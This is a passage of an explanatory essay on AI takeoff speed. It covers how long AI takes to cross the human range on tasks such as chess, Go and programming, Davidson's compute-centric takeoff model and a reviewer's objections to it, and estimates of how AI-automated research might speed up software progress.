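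The human range also looks narrower when measured as a share of calendar time than as a share of the doublings in computing power. Suppose the computing power behind leading AI programs grew by 38% a year for the first seventy years, as it did in chess, and fourfold a year for the last five. Those five years would be 7% of the time but contain about a quarter of the doublings. Their share of the doublings would be smaller if the rapid growth began earlier, as it probably did.

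### Imitation and knowledge

Several replies to the concession defended a version of the original argument. On one view, the slow crossing is peculiar to language models, which learn by imitating human writing. A model can go from random output to roughly an ordinary person's level in a single training run lasting months because text by ordinary people is plentiful, but further progress depends on slower research because text by geniuses is scarce. An AI that learned in some other way might not slow down at the same place.

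AlphaStar shows that imitation can work like this. Copying human games made it better than 84% of ranked players, but it needed a different kind of training to go further. Imitation can't explain the long crossing in chess, though, because those programs didn't learn by copying people. Critics of this reply also noted that language models' measured abilities kept rising at least as fast after developers began relying less on imitation. Results from 2026 support the critics, since models reached the top of programming contests partly by practicing on problems that a computer could mark.

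A second defence is that language models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. They have read far more than any person, including many worked solutions, but they need many more examples than a person does to learn something new. If extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence would, AI could move slowly through the human range even though only small differences between brains separate an ordinary person from a genius.

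*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) had already drawn a similar distinction between the ability to learn and the competence that results from it. "Intelligent" can describe a child who learns quickly or an expert who performs well. Magnus Carlsen beats an ordinary player mainly because he has played for hours a day since he was five, not because he learns thousands of times faster. On this view, people vary widely in competence but much less in how quickly they learn, and most of the remaining variation comes from "broken parts" like those in Grace's argument.

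Distinguishing competence from the ability to learn is the most promising way to reconcile Yudkowsky's view with the historical record. Crossing times measure competence, and much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games of Go, while AlphaGo Zero needed roughly 2.4 million to surpass the program that beat him. An AI that learned as efficiently as a human might cross the range of human competence quickly at many tasks.

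Nobody has shown that this will happen. Developers of game programs have had little reason to make them learn from fewer games, because a computer can easily generate more, so the number of games the programs need may not reflect a fundamental limit. Human learning ability may also vary more than the 2019 essay suggests. The essay gives little direct evidence beyond observing that people read and follow lectures at similar speeds, and it concludes that the implications for takeoff are not obvious.

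### Whether a single scale makes sense

Both of Yudkowsky's diagrams depend on the assumption that one line can rank every mind from mouse to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single line can do this. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing that ability to one number requires a list of tasks and a weight for each, and there is no neutral way to choose them. A different but equally reasonable list would give a different ranking.

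"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" calls AI strange because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Current language models score above the human average on IQ tests, for example, but this doesn't show that they match people more broadly. Even if high scores go with broader abilities in humans, they may not in machines.

How far an AI has crossed the human range can depend on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a beginner scores 0 and the best human scores 100, and an AI scores 100 at contest programming and −20 at housework. With equal weights, its average is 40, well inside the human range. If programming counts for 90%, the average is 88, close to the top. If housework counts for 90%, the average is −8, and the AI hasn't yet entered the range.

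Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't deny that AI could improve rapidly or become far more capable than people. On any single scale, an AI that improves gradually from below human level to above it must pass through human level, but it need not resemble a human when it does. The dates when it enters and leaves the human range depend on how the scale weights different abilities. Yudkowsky's judgement that AI reached village-idiot level with GPT-4o or o1 therefore depends on a choice of weights, and so does any claim that the whole crossing took five years.

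## From crossing times to takeoff speed

A crossing time covers one task, but takeoff involves nearly all cognitive work. To predict takeoff speed from crossing times, a forecaster also needs to know how far apart in time AI's successes on different tasks will be, and whether AI will speed up its own development. Davidson (2023) tried to model both in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Part of his evidence comes from the range of human performance on single tasks, including Go.

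### Two definitions of takeoff

Paul Christiano, as quoted by AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

A slow takeoff in this sense is still very fast by ordinary standards. Output has to grow by 19% a year to double in four years, compared with about 3% recently. The quickest doubling in the historical figures in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* took 15 years and ended in 1977. Nick Bostrom uses the terms differently, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries and a fast one lasting minutes to days.

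A LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, explains how abrupt Christiano's slow takeoff could be. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and AI's output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
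| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

World output first doubles in a single year between years 4 and 5. In the four years before that, it rises from 1.01 to 2, which is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would push it slightly over. So the takeoff counts as slow, even though AI goes from producing 1% as much as people to three times as much in five years. It would count as fast if AI's output grew much faster than threefold a year.

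Davidson defines takeoff by what AI can do rather than by its effect on output. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything the brain does at work, even a plumber's second-to-second decisions about what to do. "Readily" means that employers could make the necessary changes within a year and profit from them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people who do those tasks.

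Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson acknowledges that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because automating a single activity, such as driving, could be enough to reach it, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then.

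Neither definition matches a crossing time. Christiano's depends on how much people use AI, and regulation or a shortage of equipment can delay adoption. Davidson's measures the share of tasks, weighted by earnings, on which AI can replace professionals. At 20%, AI might be better than anyone at those tasks and useless at the rest. Because of the weighting, the 49-year crossing in chess would hardly have affected his measure.

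Davidson's takeoff also ends where Bostrom's begins, with AI that can do all cognitive work about as well as a human professional. His best guess is that AI would then far surpass human ability in less than a year, unless people deliberately slowed it down.

### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

Davidson assumes that AI's abilities depend on the effective compute used to train it. Developers can increase this by spending more, buying cheaper computation or finding better algorithms. The effective compute gap is how many times more of it they need for AI that can do all cognitive tasks than for AI that can do 20% of them. His basic estimate is

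takeoff time ≈ effective compute gap ÷ yearly growth in effective compute

with both measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A gap of 2 is a hundredfold increase, for example, and a gap of 4 is ten-thousandfold. Spending, the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms multiply together, so their growth rates in orders of magnitude add up.

A set of slides on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives these growth rates:

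| Source of growth | Last decade, per year | While crossing the gap, per year |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computation | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Growth of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year is about a twentyfold annual increase. Spending grows more slowly than before because budgets and the world's chip supply are limited. Hardware and algorithms improve about twice as fast because AI helps with the research.

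The slides then work through three scenarios:

| Scenario | Gap | Growth per year | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | about 6 months |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | about 16 years |

The longest crossing time is 32 times the shortest, with a factor of eight from the gap and a factor of four from the growth rate. Crossing a gap of 8 with growth of 2 a year would take only four years, so even a very large gap doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

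Davidson pairs a small gap with fast growth because developers could cross much of a small gap just by using a larger share of the world's chips. If AI that can do everything is fairly easy to train, they will still be using a small share when they start crossing the gap.

The 2023 summary gives several other estimates:

| Method | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| Gap of 4, growth of 0.5 a year, no help from AI | 8 years |
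| Simulation of the economy, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Same simulation, with AI's help | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

The last figure is lower partly because Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI was already more capable than it was at the time. This reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3. In the middle 80% of the simulations, takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His own final estimate was wider, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

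These forecasts rest on guessed inputs, some of which quickly became outdated. Davidson assumed that investment would speed up sharply around 2034, once people recognised AI's economic potential. When Scott Alexander reviewed the model on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, he already thought that date was far too late.

### How Davidson used human ranges

Nobody has measured the effective compute gap. Davidson combined several kinds of weak evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5:

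| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains | over 3, best guess 5 | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | over 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size in different animals | 3 | 2 |
| Longer tasks needing more training | over 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

He also set an upper limit on the gap. His median guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run by mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so the gap could be at most about 12 orders of magnitude. He thought that even a system trained with 300 times as much effective compute as that run would be able to do less than 20% of tasks, which lowered the limit to about 9 orders of magnitude.

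The human range is clearest in Go. Davidson put an intermediate amateur about 2,800 Elo points below the best player. He estimated from DeepMind's results that each doubling of training computation added 300 to 700 points. At that rate, crossing the range would take four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. AlphaGo Zero used about 12 times as much computation to surpass AlphaGo Lee as to reach beginner level, an increase near the low end of Davidson's estimate.

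Another estimate from Go is fairly close. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures AI progress in standard deviations of human ability within a profession. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. AlphaGo Zero seems to have gained two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training computation, so going from the median player to the best would take 1.3 to 2.5 orders of magnitude more training computation.

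Language models appear to improve more slowly. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Redwood Research roughly estimates a gain of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, so going from median to best human performance would take about 4 orders of magnitude. Davidson's more subjective estimate is similar. He judged from using GPT-2 and GPT-3 that two more improvements as large as the one between them would take a model from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. This implied a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude, which he cut to 4 because newer training methods get more out of the same increase in compute.

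The table's best guess of 5 is higher than the estimates based on either Go or language models. Davidson raised it because crossing the human range in one domain is easier than crossing it in every domain of paid work. The figure therefore already allows for differences between tasks, which human ranges don't measure.

For those differences, he used projections of when larger language models would score 90% on various tests. The easiest test would need 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less training computation than the hardest. He reduced this to 3 to account for better training methods, then added 2 because paid work is more varied than language tests. He also compared AlphaStar with OpenAI's first GPT model. AlphaStar has a similar number of parameters but took about 20,000 times as much computation to train.

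The brain-size estimate resembles the argument that the human range is narrow. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, so a tenfold increase, or 24 successive increases of 10%, would add about 110. Davidson thought going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would be enough to cross the gap. Training a model ten times larger also takes about ten times as much data, and so about 100 times as much computation, which gives a gap of 2 orders of magnitude. He raised this to 2 to 3 because computers are unusually good at some tasks, such as multiplying seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

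### The reviewer's objection

A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought that human ranges within single domains were the wrong kind of evidence about the size of the gap. The gap depends on how much harder it is to train AI for the most difficult useful tasks than for the easiest ones. AI had already crossed the human range in some domains without entering it in others, and we can't infer how much more computation those other domains need from how much the crossings took.

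The range of human performance on one task could be too wide to use for estimating takeoff speed. Only the very best Go players make a living from the game, and much of the difference in skill among the rest comes from practice and motivation. An AI's progress from novice to strong amateur would require extra computation but wouldn't automate any paid work.

It could also be far too small. Suppose crossing the human range takes only one order of magnitude more computation on each task, but the hardest task needs a million times as much computation to enter that range as the easiest. Mastering the hardest task then takes six orders of magnitude more computation than mastering the easiest.

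The reviewer proposed picturing tasks as a landscape, an image borrowed from Hans Moravec. Area stands for economic value, and height for how difficult a task is for AI compared with people. AI's abilities are a rising flood, and the gap is how much further the water must rise to cover the highest peak after it has covered 20% of the land. Estimating the gap requires comparing the heights of different places, not just measuring the slope of a single hill.

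Davidson doesn't seem to have published a separate reply, but he answers part of the objection in his report. He warns that Go underestimates the gap because it is only one game. He also repeats the calculation starting from slightly below professional level, which halves the range to between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, and he includes Moravec's landscape. But he still gives within-domain evidence a weight of 3 out of 5, which seems too high, since an amateur's progress at Go has so little to do with which jobs AI can do.

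The reviewer also objected to averaging the different kinds of evidence, because several kinds only set a minimum for the gap, and a forecaster with several minimums should use the largest. Some minimums might even need to be added together. If language tasks span 4 orders of magnitude, and tasks that need training like AlphaStar's add another 4, the total gap would be at least 8. At Davidson's median growth rate, takeoff across 8 orders of magnitude would take about six years instead of three, which is still short compared with most of the board-game crossings.

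The same reviewer still thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be faster than Davidson predicted, because new techniques, such as getting language models to reason step by step, could improve AI in ways that effective compute doesn't capture. Google's Minerva, which used this technique, passed 40% on the MATH benchmark little more than a year after a forecast based on model size had put that score far out of reach.

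Better algorithms may also help more at larger scales. The reviewer compared transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an older type. In one set of experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. If it kept growing at that rate from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, a forecast based on a constant advantage would underestimate the transformer's gain about 150-fold. Progress could then be considerably faster than Davidson's growth rates suggest.

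### Narrow tasks and wide tasks

We can infer little about takeoff speed from how long AI takes to cross the human range on each task. Suppose every task is worth the same amount, and AI can do a task once it matches the best human. In one world, AI crosses the human range on each task in three years, but the start dates are spread evenly over twenty years. In another, each crossing takes twenty years, but all of them start within three years. AI's first and last crossings then finish twenty years apart in the first world, but at most three years apart in the second.

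| | Three-year crossings, scattered starts | Twenty-year crossings, close starts |
|---|---|---|
| First task starts | year 0 | year 0 |
| Last task starts | year 20 | year 3 |
| First task finishes | year 3 | year 20 |
| AI can do 20% of tasks | year 7 | year 20.6 |
| AI can do all tasks | year 23 | year 23 |
| Takeoff on Davidson's definition | 16 years | 2.4 years |

Takeoff is slower in the world with short crossings than in the world with long ones. When all tasks take equally long to cross, the length of the crossing doesn't affect how long takeoff lasts. If each crossing in the first world took thirty years instead of three, AI would reach both 20% and 100% of tasks 27 years later, so takeoff would still last 16 years.

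Setting the endpoint inside the human range doesn't change this either. If AI could replace a professional halfway through each crossing, both milestones would come earlier by the same amount.

Real crossing times differ, and these differences can affect takeoff. The finish date is the start date plus the crossing time, so the spread of finish dates follows the usual rule for a sum:

Var(finish) = Var(start) + Var(crossing) + 2 Cov(start, crossing)

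Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Cov is the covariance, which is negative if tasks that start later tend to have shorter crossings. The average crossing time doesn't appear in the formula, so a forecaster would learn more from knowing whether later-starting tasks tend to have shorter crossings than from knowing that the typical crossing takes 18 years.

In the cases with usable dates, the dates when AI surpassed the best humans are closer together than the dates when it reached beginner level. AI reached beginner level in checkers in 1956 and in contest programming in about 2021, a difference of about 65 years. The finish dates are only about 30 to 45 years apart, depending on when programs surpassed the best Othello players. But this comparison leaves out tasks that AI hasn't finished crossing, such as driving, so it understates how far apart the finish dates will eventually be.

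Recent AI looks more like the world where AI starts crossing the human range at different times for different tasks. By late 2026, OpenAI's models had beaten the best contest programmers, while leading models controlling a simulated robot couldn't get any laundry into a washing machine. Part of that difficulty is physical, but Davidson's definition of cognitive work includes deciding how a worker should move. Takeoff as he defines it can't end until AI can do this too, however quickly it improves at programming.

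With scattered starts, AI would be superhuman at some jobs for years while people still did others without it. With close starts, AI would be mediocre at every job for nearly two decades, then match the best people at all of them within three years. Someone watching a single task in that case would see slow, steady progress and could easily miss how close the takeoff was.

### When AI does the research

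In all the board games, people did the research that moved machines through the human range. Even AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play, used a training method that people invented. A forecast based on those crossings therefore assumes that research will continue at a human pace. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, would make that assumption false.

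Suppose a crossing would take twenty years at today's pace, but AI doubles the speed of research after five years and doubles it again after another five. The first five years produce five years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the next five produce ten. The remaining five years' worth takes a year and a quarter, so the crossing takes 11¼ years. Assuming that today's pace continues would cause a larger error for tasks whose crossing starts later, because more of the work on them would happen at the faster pace.

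Davidson models this by asking what happens when AI takes over some research tasks but not others. If AI does half of them, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so research goes at least twice as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction x of the tasks, the minimum speed-up is

1/(1 − x)

which is 1.25 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 4 at 75% and 10 at 90%. The speed-up could be larger, because AI might do far more of its own tasks than people ever did. In Davidson's model, the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)³, or 8 when AI does half the tasks. Beyond that, the tasks people still do hold everything back.

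The minimum alone makes a large difference to takeoff. Let p be the fraction of the gap that developers have crossed, and suppose AI's share of research tasks rises evenly from 20% to 100% as p goes from 0 to 1. People's share is then 0.8 − 0.8p, and the takeoff time, as a fraction of what it would be without AI's help, is

∫₀¹ (0.8 − 0.8p) dp = 0.4

So takeoff is 2½ times as fast, the same as the overall speed-up in Davidson's simulations. The agreement is partly coincidence, since the simulations also include diminishing returns and several kinds of delay. But the calculation does show that even a large feedback effect can shorten the total time only moderately, because AI does only a small share of the research early on.

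The effect could be much larger once AI does all the research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) considers whether software could then improve faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would lead to still better software. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more effort to find.

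The outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the amount of research AI can do is proportional to the quality of the software, each doubling of software takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. Davidson's 2023 model used an r of about 1.25, so each doubling would take 13% less time than the last. With an r of 0.8, each would take 19% longer and progress would gradually slow down.

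Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Their evidence includes OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to run an image-recognition program at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They acknowledge that software progress is hard to measure, since much of it is AI doing new things rather than doing old things with less computation. A modest error in either growth rate could move r from above 1 to below it.

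The first doubling of AI software quality might come very soon after full automation. Alexander quotes a calculation that starts with 20,000 human researchers who double the quality every two years, or 40,000 years of work per doubling. It assumes that by the time AI can do all the research, the next doubling is 100 times harder and takes 4 million years of work. If developers can run 100 million AI researchers, each as productive as a person, the work takes 0.04 years, or about two weeks, which the calculation rounds up to about a month. This assumes that 100 million researchers can work at once without slowing each other down.

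Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to an explosion. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers can run only so many experiments at a time, however many ideas they have. Training each new generation of AI can also take months, so software can't double every two weeks if each doubling needs a new training run. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could speed up both experiments and training runs, so neither obstacle necessarily prevents an explosion. Davidson's reviewer raised a related problem. Growth can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between finding an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero, and a forecaster has to explain why it would.

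By early 2025, AI companies were already using AI to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. AI may therefore have sped up the recent crossings in mathematics and programming, though it is hard to say by how much. Eth and Davidson report that leading systems could beat human experts at some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but that people gained more from extra time. Since then, OpenAI's system has won a programming contest in which people spend hours improving a single solution, but AI research projects can take months and rarely come with a program that scores every attempt.

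Task length also affects Davidson's gap. If a model gets useful feedback every ten seconds on one job but only after a month of work on another, the second could take about 100,000 times as much computation to learn. That alone would create a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gave the argument little weight because he thought the concept behind it was of debatable use. He also didn't know whether training AI to do all tasks would involve much longer waits for feedback than training it to do 20% of them.

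### Extrapolating from the best researcher

Redwood Research's article proposes a way to use a crossing time directly. The method is to start with the time AI takes to go from the level of the median employee at an AI company to the level of the best few researchers, then estimate how many more steps of that size AI would take in the year after it automates all AI research.

The article's central guess is that this year would bring as much progress as five years at the earlier pace. If AI had taken two years to go from median to best human performance, five years' worth of progress would be 2½ more steps of that size. Each step is about three standard deviations, so AI would end the year roughly 7½ standard deviations above where it began. The article's guess for effective compute leads to a similar figure. Effective compute would rise by 6 orders of magnitude that year, and at 1.2 standard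 deviations per order of magnitude, AI would gain 7.2 standard deviations. Effective compute would be growing three times as fast as in Davidson's aggressive scenario.

The method needs a correction if AI was already speeding up research during the step. Suppose the step took one calendar year, but research was going three times as fast as it would have with people alone. The step represents three years of ordinary progress, so five years' worth would bring only 1.7 more steps instead of five. Forecasters who skip this correction count AI's contribution twice. The article cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up research substantially before it can do all of it, as a case that would need this correction.

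The largest uncertainty is whether a step above the best human resembles a step below it. The article notes that some abilities may bring little extra benefit beyond the human range, and that AI's strengths may differ too much from people's for the comparison to work. It also says progress near the top of the human range will probably be slower than the standard-deviation estimate implies, partly because of how long AI has taken to cross that range. The method can't yet produce a forecast from observed data alone, because it depends on the rate of progress just before AI fully automates AI research.
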